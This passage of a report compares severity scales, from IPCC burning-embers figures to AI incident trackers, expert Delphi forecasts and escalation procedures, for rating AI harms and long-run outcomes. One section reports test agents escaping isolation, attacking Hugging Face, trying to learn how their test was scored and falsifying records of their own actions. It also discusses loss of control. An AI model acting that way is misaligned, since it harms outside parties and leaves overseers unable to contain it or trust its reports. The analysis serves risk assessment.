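The boundary between white and yellow depends on what scientists know as well as on how much harm there is. With better records, they could detect damage at a lower temperature, and yellow would begin lower on the column even though the damage was the same. The boundary between red and purple depends largely on whether anyone can undo the harm or adapt to it. A scale that copies these definitions therefore won't measure a single quantity.

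The figure also partly separates severity from probability. The columns show how serious the risks would be at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, and in the Sixth Assessment a graph beside them shows how much the world might warm under different emissions scenarios. Two people who disagree about future emissions can therefore use the same columns. The separation is only partial because experts also consider how likely the harm is at a given temperature when they choose a risk level.

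This arrangement needs a single quantity that, like warming, makes all five kinds of harm worse as it rises, and it isn't obvious that AI has one.

### How experts place a transition

In the Sixth Assessment, a group of five to ten experts, most of them IPCC authors, rated each reason for concern. The groups used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgments when the evidence doesn't give a direct answer. O'Neill and colleagues describe the steps.

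The organizers first gave each group of experts the level definitions, tables of published findings, and four criteria for judging a risk: how large the consequences would be, how likely they are, when they would occur and how long they would last, and how well people or ecosystems could respond.

Each expert then worked alone. For every transition between levels, the expert gave the lowest and highest temperatures at which it might occur and a best estimate, with a level of confidence and reasons for each answer. The best estimate is a median, so the expert should think the true value is equally likely to be above or below it.

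The facilitators removed the names and sent the answers back to the group. The experts then met online and discussed the answers openly until they agreed on one set of values. They were instructed to reason as a "rational impartial observer", meaning someone with no stake in the outcome who has heard all the arguments. The two rounds took about four to six weeks. Authors who hadn't taken part reviewed the results afterwards but didn't change any of the temperatures.

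The groups give their answers as ranges, and the figure shows each range as a gradual change from one color to the next. A hundredth of a degree of warming therefore barely changes the shade of a column, whereas an asteroid can jump two or more levels on the Torino scale when its chance of impact rises from 0.99% to 1.01%. But officials who need a clear trigger for action must choose a point within the range themselves.

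Each transition also has a confidence statement (low, medium, high or very high), based on how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. Experts can often gain confidence by widening the range. For global aggregate impacts, they had medium confidence that the transition to very high risk lies between 2.5°C and 4.5°C, but only low confidence in a narrower range of 2.7°C to 3.7°C. A range without a confidence statement can be misleading, because a narrow range may mean that experts know a lot or that they have accepted a higher risk of being wrong.

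For large-scale singular events, the group gave a range of 2.5°C to 4.0°C for the same transition, with low confidence and no best estimate. Forecasters of long-run AI outcomes would probably also need the option of omitting a best estimate.

### Coral reefs, sea ice and other threatened systems

The column for unique and threatened systems has changed a great deal since the Fifth Assessment. The table shows the warming at each transition, in degrees Celsius, including the values from the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming.

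| Transition | Fifth Assessment, 2014 | Special report, 2018 | Sixth Assessment, 2022: range | Best estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | Below 0.6 | Already passed | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 | Very high |
| Moderate to high | About 1.6 | About 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.9 | Very high |
| High to very high | About 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.0 | 1.5 | High |

The first transition depends on when scientists could see the effects of climate change. Its range begins at about 0.4°C of warming, the level reached when they first detected damage to coral reefs in the 1980s. It ends at 0.7°C because by the 1990s they had also observed effects on mountaintop ecosystems and on species that need sea ice.

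The experts needed evidence of severe and widespread harm for the transition to high risk, and by 2022 they could find it in the recent past. In 2015 and 2016, half the coral died in shallow reefs across the northern and central two-thirds of the Great Barrier Reef. In 2018, new corals settled there at only 11% of the usual rate. The area of Arctic sea ice in late summer and early autumn had shrunk by a quarter since the 1980s. Scientists had also attributed extinctions to climate change for the first time, including that of the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that lived on a small Australian island.

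The transition to very high risk rests mainly on projections. The 2018 report projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5°C. The experts also considered whether people could prevent such losses, and concluded that the ability to adapt was limited, as the definition of "very high" requires. Larger nature reserves would help many species on land, but not a species that has already moved to the top of its mountain, or one that hunts on summer sea ice after the ice has gone. Restoring ecosystems on a much larger scale would compete with farming for land.

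The world was on average about 1.1°C warmer in the decade to 2020 than in the late nineteenth century. That much warming put the risk to these systems at moderate under the Fifth Assessment's temperature thresholds, and most of the way from moderate to high under the Sixth's.

### Five ratings and no total

The Sixth Assessment's transitions for all five columns are below, with the best estimate first and the range in parentheses.

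| Reason for concern | To moderate | To high | To very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.5 (0.4–0.7) | 0.9 (0.7–1.2) | 1.5 (1.2–2.0) |
| Extreme weather events | 0.5 (0.5–0.7) | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 2.0 (1.8–2.5) |
| Distribution of impacts | 0.8 (0.7–1.0) | 1.8 (1.5–2.0) | 3.0 (2.0–3.5) |
| Global aggregate impacts | 1.3 (1.0–1.5) | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | 2.7 to 3.7 (2.5–4.5) |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.9 (0.7–1.0) | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | None given (2.5–4.0) |

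*Warming in degrees Celsius above the average for 1850–1900.*

A government that considers the loss of most coral reefs dangerous can use the first row to argue for a limit of 1.5°C or lower, while one that cares only about worldwide totals can use the fourth row to argue for a higher limit. The two can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what "dangerous" means. The introduction to the main findings in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001), which member governments approved, similarly explains that the findings concern different dimensions of climate change and that none is paramount.

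*Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) scores undetectable risk as 0, moderate as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3, with fractions for the transitions. At 2°C, the five columns score about 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. To combine the columns into one number, we can average these scores, which gives 2.1, or slightly above "high".

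But this average assumes that the levels are equally spaced. If each level were ten times as bad as the one below, the values would be about 1,000, 316, 100, 32 and 32. Their average is 296, or 2.5 on the index, halfway from high to very high. Taking the highest level, as regulators do with INES, would give 3. We can't tell from the definitions of the levels which of these answers is right, and all of them hide that coral reefs are at much higher risk than the world economy.

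Marbaix and colleagues acknowledge that any such index is partly arbitrary. They often use medians instead of averages, so that a low rating for one risk doesn't cancel out a high rating for another.

Separate ratings would also suit the unamendable constitution from earlier in this report. A panel could rate the harm to its human citizens as low and the harm to digital minds as very high, without deciding how much one group's comfort makes up for the other's suffering. But anyone choosing between that constitution and another future would still have to decide that.

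### Why the transitions moved

Most transitions between risk levels have moved to lower temperatures since 2001. Zommers and colleagues report that the average midpoint of the transition from moderate to high risk fell from 2.85°C in the Third Assessment to 1.5°C in the Fourth (2007). The temperature at which large-scale singular events become a high risk fell from about 5.5°C in 2001 to below 2°C in 2018.

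New evidence explains much of this. For example, the Fifth Assessment moved the transition for singular events mainly because scientists had found that ice sheets shrank a great deal during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Later observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already becoming unstable.

But a transition can also move because the definitions changed. In 2001, white meant virtually no impact or risk, while in 2014 it meant that scientists couldn't yet detect impacts and attribute them to climate change. Damage that was real but hard to attribute could therefore be yellow under the old definition and white under the new one. This probably helps explain why the Fifth Assessment placed some risks from extreme weather at slightly higher temperatures than the Fourth had.

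Only two of the nineteen authors who worked on the relevant chapter in 2007 had also worked on it in 2001, and neither group used a documented procedure. Some of the difference between the two reports could have come from the choice of authors, and nobody can now measure how much.

Scientists have also revised their estimates of past warming, but that has made little difference. Marbaix and colleagues calculate that the revision would raise the Fifth Assessment's temperatures by about 0.08°C, while several transitions moved by roughly 1°C between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. The revision would slightly widen the gap between the two assessments, because the Sixth's transitions are at lower temperatures.

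Zommers and colleagues think advances in science account for most of the changes, though they say a full analysis was beyond the scope of their review. Several of them helped produce the ratings, so they know the process well but aren't independent judges of it. The IPCC could test their view by asking one group of experts to rate the old evidence under the new definitions. Any difference between those ratings and the IPCC's new ones would come from new evidence.

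When the IPCC compares assessments, it usually shows only how the ratings changed. IPCC (2025) describes a figure from the Sixth Assessment that puts the 2014 and 2022 columns side by side, with lines connecting the midpoints between moderate and high risk. The lines show that the ratings have become more severe, but not why.

### The figure missing from the Fourth Assessment

The Fourth Assessment updated the five ratings in words, but the published chapter and its summary for policymakers contained no burning embers figure for the five concerns. Other chapters of the same report did use similar colors for ecosystems and for particular sectors. Early drafts had a space for the missing figure, but during the report's preparation some people objected that both the choice of the five concerns and the levels at each temperature depended too heavily on expert judgment.

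Joel Smith, one of three leaders of the 2001 chapter, published the updated figure with colleagues in a scientific journal in 2009. They defended the ratings on the grounds that the underlying judgments had gone through three rounds of IPCC review and governments had approved them in the summaries.

This is a good answer to the charge that the judgments were careless, but it doesn't show that another group of experts would have reached the same ones. Reviewers can check whether a rating is reasonable given the evidence, but several different ratings might be reasonable.

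The critics' objection applied equally to the text, which relied on the same judgments as the figure. Leaving out the figure made the conclusions harder to notice but no more objective. Designers of a scale should probably expect most political resistance to be about the figure.

### Value judgments inside the columns

With separate columns, governments decide how much each concern matters, but experts still make value judgments within each column. The Fourth Assessment listed seven criteria for choosing what to be concerned about, applied six, and left the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers. But experts still have to decide which reefs, glaciers and communities belong in the first column, and which losses there are severe enough to be marked red.

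The Sixth Assessment also generally gives harms that develop over very long periods less weight in its ratings than imminent ones, although a very large or irreversible change can still count heavily. That may be sensible for governments planning the next few decades, but it would be a strange rule for a scale of long-run outcomes, where nearly everything at stake lies in the distant future.

Worldwide totals can also hide who suffers. The 2001 chapter warned that they "treat gains for some as cancelling out losses for others", and that the weight given to each impact is necessarily subjective. If warming raises harvests in Canada and lowers them by the same amount in Ethiopia, the total is unchanged, though some Ethiopians may starve. The framework therefore has a separate column for the distribution of impacts.

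That column only partly solves the problem. Most of the studies behind it compare countries and regions, so it can miss poor people in rich countries and differences between neighboring villages. The column for global totals covers both economic damage and the loss of species. Economists' estimates vary widely, so the experts relied heavily on evidence about biodiversity to set the lower end of the transition to very high risk. They still had to combine unlike harms, though less than they would have with a single column for everything.

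### How much people adapt

The same warming does less harm to people who have prepared for it. The Sixth Assessment's five columns show the risks with little or no adaptation beyond what people already do, such as small local changes to existing practices. In one study that the IPCC cites, deaths from heat become a high risk at about 1.5°C in a future where adaptation is difficult, but not until 1.8°C in one where it is somewhat easier.

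Under this assumption, the columns show what could happen if governments neglect adaptation, but they aren't forecasts. A reader who sees a very high risk from extreme weather at 2°C might wrongly conclude that flood defenses and early warnings can't reduce it.

The columns also leave out harm caused by the response to climate change. Planting bioenergy crops over huge areas could limit warming but damage food production and wildlife. The figure would show the lower temperature but not the damage. Policies to prevent an AI catastrophe can also do harm, as with the world government that prevents extinction but permanently lowers the value of civilization. A scale that rated only the original danger would leave out that harm.

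### More formal procedures

Many of the early complaints were about transparency. The transitions in the 2001 report were settled in meetings, and the report didn't document how, so nobody could check whether a different procedure would have changed the results. Two IPCC special reports in 2019 tried more formal methods, which Zommers and colleagues describe.

For the report on land, eight authors built a database from more than 300 articles and agreed on numbers for each level of risk. For example, a risk could be moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land. Treating harm to people and harm to land as comparable is a value judgment, but one that readers can see and object to. The authors then gave anonymous estimates in two rounds and settled the remaining differences in a facilitated discussion.

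The experts' estimates didn't always converge in the second round. For the stability of food supplies, their estimates for the first and last transitions moved closer together, but those for the transition from moderate to high risk hardly changed. The experts agreed on a range for that transition only after the discussion.

The report on oceans scored the risk from rising seas in four kinds of coastal area, using nine measures such as flooding, erosion and the density of buildings. It subtracted points for measures that would reduce the risk, then converted the total, between 0 and 75, into a risk level. It did this for two amounts of adaptation so readers could compare them. The scoring made the reasoning easier to trace, but it didn't use repeated rounds of independent estimates, and the scores still needed validation.

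Zommers and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. They also want the IPCC to publish its procedure before the experts begin, release the tables of evidence and scores, use the same definitions in every report, and appoint a moderator who is neither an author of the chapter nor one of the experts.

The Sixth Assessment adopted several of these ideas, including anonymous first estimates and a written protocol. But all three of its facilitators had worked on the chapter, and one is also listed as the leader of the group for the distribution of impacts. The table of final temperatures in O'Neill and colleagues shows what each group agreed on but not how far apart its members were at the start. Some critics had asked the IPCC to report the full range of expert judgments and any disagreements. A range that everyone proposed independently is better evidence for a policymaker than the same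 range reached after a long negotiation.

### From five columns to more than a hundred

IPCC authors now use burning embers for much narrower risks, such as wildfires, water shortages in southern Europe and the loss of particular ocean ecosystems. Marbaix and colleagues collected all the columns from the Third Assessment to the Sixth in a public database. Almost 90% of them come from the Sixth Assessment cycle, which began with the special report of 2018.

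They analyzed 121 columns from that cycle, leaving out the five reasons for concern and the cases with high adaptation. At 1.5°C, about a third of the risks are at least halfway from moderate to high. The median risk reaches "high" at 2°C in the regional chapters and 2.3°C in the global ones. These results are close to the IPCC's separate ratings for the distribution of impacts and for global totals. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because many of the same studies and authors contributed to both.

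The detailed columns also show that, at 2°C, the risk is very high for warm-water corals but undetectable for cold-water corals and the ecosystems of the deep-sea plains. An average rating for "ocean ecosystems" would be far too low for warm-water corals and too high for the other two.

The scale saturates here too, with at least a tenth of the risks already at the top level by 2°C to 2.5°C of warming. This is realistic for some risks, since an extinct species can't be harmed further, but others can still get worse.

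Experts had high or very high confidence in about 40% of the transitions between risk levels and low confidence in about 15%. Most of the low ratings were for the transition to very high risk. Scientists can observe the beginnings of harm, but for the worst levels they rely on projections, and fewer studies examine large amounts of warming. Confidence would probably also be lowest for the top tiers of an AI scale, which would describe outcomes that nobody has seen.

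Adaptation makes a large difference where experts considered it. For people and the services they get from nature, a high level of adaptation reduces the median risk at 2°C from high to moderate. But authors had compared two or more levels of adaptation for only 29 risks, and about half of the high-adaptation columns stop at 2°C or 3°C. None of them covers risks to ecosystems themselves.

Regional coverage is also incomplete. The chapters on Asia and on Central and South America have no burning embers. A draft of the Central and South America chapter included a figure, but it was removed because of trouble carrying out the expert elicitation. Someone comparing regions could easily mistake a missing column for a low risk, so a published scale should distinguish "not assessed" from its lowest level.

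The IPCC plans to update its technical guidelines on impacts and adaptation for the Seventh Assessment, which is now under way. Marbaix and colleagues see this as a chance to make the columns more consistent. They recommend that authors cover every region, rate each risk at several levels of adaptation, and briefly explain every transition when they make the judgment. They also suggest adding columns for the side effects of climate policies and for futures in which warming passes 1.5°C and later falls. When authors rate a risk again, they should keep its earlier definition unless they have a good reason to change it, so that readers can tell whether the danger looks worse or only the definition has changed.

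## Rating AI incidents and risks on existing severity scales

The AI Incident Tracker, an MIT project, rates different kinds of harm separately, as the IPCC does, but for events that have already happened. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of these kinds, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy, come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to find out what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

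A language model assigns the ratings, because the number of reports is growing too fast for people to read them all. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of the tool, in which the model summarized each incident and listed the harms. It then rated those harms from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, and two levels is the difference between "minor" and "severe".

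The tracker now covers about 1,600 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share involving fraud, scams or targeted manipulation and the share caused intentionally both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. The initiative's earlier analysis, *High Severity Multiple Categories*, found that the number of incidents rated moderate or high for several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But reporting is voluntary, as the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns, so growing public interest in deepfakes could produce some of these trends.

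Mylius wrote of the ratings, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". A 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy, but it isn't necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm. This is sensible, but one of the ready-made charts on the tracker's website sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category, which treats every 4 as equal.

### Checking the model against people

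In June 2026 the tracker's team compared eight language models with human reviewers. As the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents on the original ten kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and settled on one answer for each, and the team used these answers as the benchmark for the models. It measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

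κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A two-level gap between ratings counts as four times the disagreement of a one-level gap. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, so they disagreed 69% as much as expected by chance. Several models agreed with the benchmark at least that closely.

This is a low standard. It may understate how well the reviewers agreed, because most incidents cause only a few kinds of harm, and chance agreement is high when most ratings are "negligible". The comparison also probably favors the models, since answers that two people have discussed should contain fewer slips than either person's first attempt. A model can also score well on agreement without being reliable. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly beat the human score for severity, but across the team's five classification tasks it repeated its own answers only 69%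 of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a similar result from a different pipeline. On a question about injuries involving self-driving cars, a model agreed with human raters slightly better (average kappa 0.69) than the raters agreed with each other (0.56). The researchers compared only a handful of pairs of raters and call the result a sanity check.

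### The Delphi study's five levels

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) adapted the tracker's original ten categories for forecasting. In late 2025, they surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in a three-round Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates between rounds, as the IPCC's experts did, but stay anonymous. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

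MIT FutureTech, an MIT research group, has published the definitions that the experts used. Three of the ten columns are below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No violations, or minor ones |
| Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
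| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes new measures. With pragmatic measures, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance and all 24 at least 5%. The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

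| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | At least 5% |

The averages make the five risks look almost identical, although the experts thought catastrophe much more likely from dangerous capabilities than from false information. Averaging severity levels treats them as equally spaced. The probabilities don't depend on that assumption and are more useful.

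They are still hard to interpret, because the experts had to do what Mylius had declined to do. When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A loss of $100 billion therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. That top level starts at $100 billion or a million deaths, which equates each death with $100,000. Wheatley and colleagues' study of nuclear accidents used $6 million per death, which would put a million deaths at $6 trillion. An expert who expected AI-assisted fraud to cost $100 billion in five years and one who expected an engineered pandemic could both have put their points on "catastrophic".

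Saeri and colleagues discuss these problems. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial boundary at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

The experts may also be more worried than most, since some of them volunteered and each rated only risks within their own expertise. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. Some of the gap between these estimates and the experts' must come from the definition and some from the choice of people, but a reader who sees only "catastrophic" can't tell how much comes from each.

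The 18 risks also shouldn't be combined by arithmetic, because they overlap and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, treating them as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one.

One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be conscious. None of the ten columns covers harm to AI systems, so the experts were supposed to adapt the column for human rights. Many found this confusing, and Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their main figures. The unamendable constitution would be similarly confusing to rate, because its worst effect is on digital minds.

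### Six levels for risk assessment

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how a nuclear plant or spacecraft might fail, how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for people who assess AI systems, with six levels of severity.

| Level | Name | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
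|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

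The boundaries for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each number is the sum of the previous two). Level 2 begins at about 21 deaths, level 3 at 21 × 34 = 714, and level 4 at 714 × 55 = 39,270. The multipliers for the last two levels are 89 and 144. The steps get larger because harm from AI can grow as it spreads through society. That is a reason for large steps at the top, but many other sequences would also produce them, and nobody has measured how AI harms grow.

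Unlike Mylius, Wisakanto and colleagues claim that the entries at each level are equivalent. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 the exchange rate is $10 million per death, a hundred times the rate implied by the Delphi study's top boundary. At level 4 it drops to $1 million, perhaps because $40 billion is a misprint for $400 billion. The unemployment column has a clearer misprint, since level 4 requires 12 million people out of work for a year and level 5 requires only 15,000.

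The word "catastrophic" therefore means very different things on the two scales. A disaster that killed a million people would be at the boundary of the Delphi study's top level but at level 4 in this table. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, enough for "catastrophic" in the Delphi study, but it is an example of level 3 here.

Assessors also estimate the likelihood of each scenario in bands that are each ten times as wide as the last, and a chart converts likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. Like the Torino scale, the chart combines the two into a single number, which hides differences at the top of the scale. A 2% chance of a global catastrophe and a 90% chance both get a 9. The assessment also produces a table that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood separately, so readers can still see the difference there.

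Some outcomes at the upper levels do not involve mass death. Level 5 examples include an AI system that enables unprecedented social control and oppression, and level 6 examples include AI systems that permanently take power away from humanity. The assessors describe how each outcome could come about, so they can include slow processes that would not appear in any incident report.

### Incidents, disasters and hazards

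The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed categories that use fewer numbers. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or comparably serious harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

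The categories are nested, like WHO's two kinds of emergency, so every disaster is also a serious incident and an incident. But "disaster" depends on who is affected as well as on how much damage occurs. A power grid failure that a rich city could handle might be a disaster in a poor one. Governments may also set their own standards for "serious", which makes the definitions easier to adopt but countries' figures harder to compare.

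Perset and Aranda classify potential harm separately from actual harm. They call an event, such as a near miss, an AI hazard if it could plausibly have led to an incident, and a serious AI hazard if it could plausibly have led to a serious incident or disaster. This avoids the nuclear scale's awkward comparison between a failed safeguard and a death, because a near miss can be a serious hazard without ranking above or below an injury.

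The definitions also allow a "series of events" to count as one incident. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one, but someone has to notice that they belong together.

### When an incident needs an international response

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for deciding which incidents other countries need to hear about. It has eight criteria and three possible results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

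An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude that kind of event, such as military use. The assessor then checks whether the incident is one of a few emergencies that call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a developer's loss of control over a system. WHO similarly requires countries to report any case of smallpox.

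If none of these applies, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones and should be judged together with them. The assessor then looks for harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale, a need to contain the problem across borders, and irreversible damage that affects other countries. Finally, the assessor checks whether the incident was a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share.

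Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents, most of them well documented. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI, a wave of sexual deepfakes, and psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. Two led to alerts, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes. The team chose the cases to cover particular dangers and judged the results itself, so the test is better evidence of where the procedure works poorly than of how often it is correct.

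The scale had the most trouble with manipulation and psychological harm. At the peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour. One image might rate a 2 or 3, and Gomez and colleagues put the whole pattern at 4 or 5. But they also report that under the scale's written definitions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining ratings across categories. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' own judgment of severity, which the scale was supposed to replace. The MIT tracker's new categories for psychological and epistemic harm fix part of this problem, but the tracker still lacks a rule for combining ratings.

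Loss of control is also poorly defined. It is on the list of emergencies, but the test case of an autonomous agent that pursued its own goals led only to an alert. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado say that severity scales and incident definitions are least developed for the risks whose course people understand least, including loss of control. They add that some influence campaigns left no trace in any AI developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence agencies and journalists. A better scale would not have helped developers report those campaigns.

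### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR evaluated.

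This was a modest event judged by the harm it did. A computer break-in that injures nobody is negligible for physical harm. METR didn't estimate what the attack cost Hugging Face, but in the Delphi study's table a cost below $1 million would be "minor" and one between $1 million and $100 million would be "substantial".

The safeguards did much worse. The agents weren't isolated, they attacked a company unrelated to their assigned tasks, the activity lasted days, and some of the records investigators would need were unreliable. A regulator applying the nuclear scale's defense-in-depth criterion by analogy might well choose level 3, the highest that criterion allows.

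| Scale | By harm done | By safeguards that failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker and Delphi study | Probably minor or substantial | No rating |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Level 1 if the damage reached $10 million | Only as evidence about future scenarios |
| OECD | AI incident | Serious AI hazard, if worse could plausibly have followed |
| Gomez and colleagues | Probably too low to escalate | Escalate if the developer lost control, otherwise probably alert |

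The last entry depends on what "loss of control" means. The agents did things that OpenAI had not authorized and that its systems were supposed to prevent, but they did not stop OpenAI from shutting them down. Two careful assessors could accept every fact in METR's report and still disagree about whether OpenAI lost control.

People who want to compensate victims or count damage need the harm rating. The failed safeguards are more informative for people trying to prevent a worse event, because agents with greater abilities or a more dangerous aim might get past the same safeguards. These failures are still weak evidence about an AI takeover, since the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Publishing both ratings would show readers that a large failure of safeguards caused little damage.

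### Extinction and slow losses

The Delphi study's top level would include both the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people but from which humanity recovered, and human extinction. If we measure outcomes by the share of achievable long-run value they preserve, a disaster that kills a million people might lose almost none of that value, while extinction would lose all of it. The top level of the INES scale also has no upper limit, but the two accidents in it differ by a factor of only about ten. The published ratings don't show whether the experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities consists almost entirely of disasters from which the world would recover or includes a substantial chance of extinction.

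Wisakanto and colleagues do better, because their top level starts at 500 million deaths and the Second World War is one level below it. But a war that killed 600 million people and left the rest to rebuild would still share level 6 with extinction. Researchers already distinguish existential risk from other catastrophic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts existential risk as only one part of catastrophic risk, which also covers events such as several million deaths.

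Chin also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. If an AI system seized a power grid, there would be an incident to report. But if governments handed decisions to AI one after another for thirty years, until nobody could take them back, no single day would stand out, and each step might look like an improvement. The MIT tracker's team says its scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

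An incident tracker can miss much of the environmental damage from AI. In an older version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident had a rating above negligible for direct environmental damage. The experts in the Delphi study gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 even with pragmatic measures. They may be too pessimistic, but the tracker can't be used to check, because data centers do their damage through daily use of electricity and materials, which never produces an incident.

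Gomez and colleagues call ongoing harms of this kind "standing conditions". Their example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm at that steady level would trigger either a permanent alarm or no response at all. They propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. For standing conditions, an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution would trigger a response.

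Looking for abnormal changes would work for a sudden rise in psychological harm but not necessarily for a steady decline. A society that lost 1% of its freedom each year would lose half its original freedom in 69 years, without an abnormal change in any single year. Officials could limit the total loss instead, but they would need a way to measure it and a fixed starting point.

The unamendable constitution might never count as an incident either, because a legislature could adopt it lawfully, with every AI system working as intended and no human worse off. An expert using the Delphi study's table to forecast its effects could call it authoritarian lock-in and give it the top level, the same as a $100 billion loss. But an expert who judged that its human citizens were free enough would find no other column for its effects on digital minds.

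All of these scales also measure harm against the world as it is, or as it was just before the event. Suppose a treaty permanently barred people from settling other star systems, and life on Earth went on as comfortably as before. Nobody would be injured or lose money or anything else they had. The treaty would rate as negligible on the MIT tracker's scale, even if it prevented nearly all of the value the future could have had.

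## Comparing the tiered scales proposed for humanity's long-run future

In 2002 Bostrom published a grid, revised in 2013, whose rows show scope and whose columns show severity, from imperceptible to crushing. The grid has a place for outcomes that would never appear in an incident tracker. For example, a treaty that kept people out of other star systems would have the widest scope on the grid, even if nobody alive today minded it.

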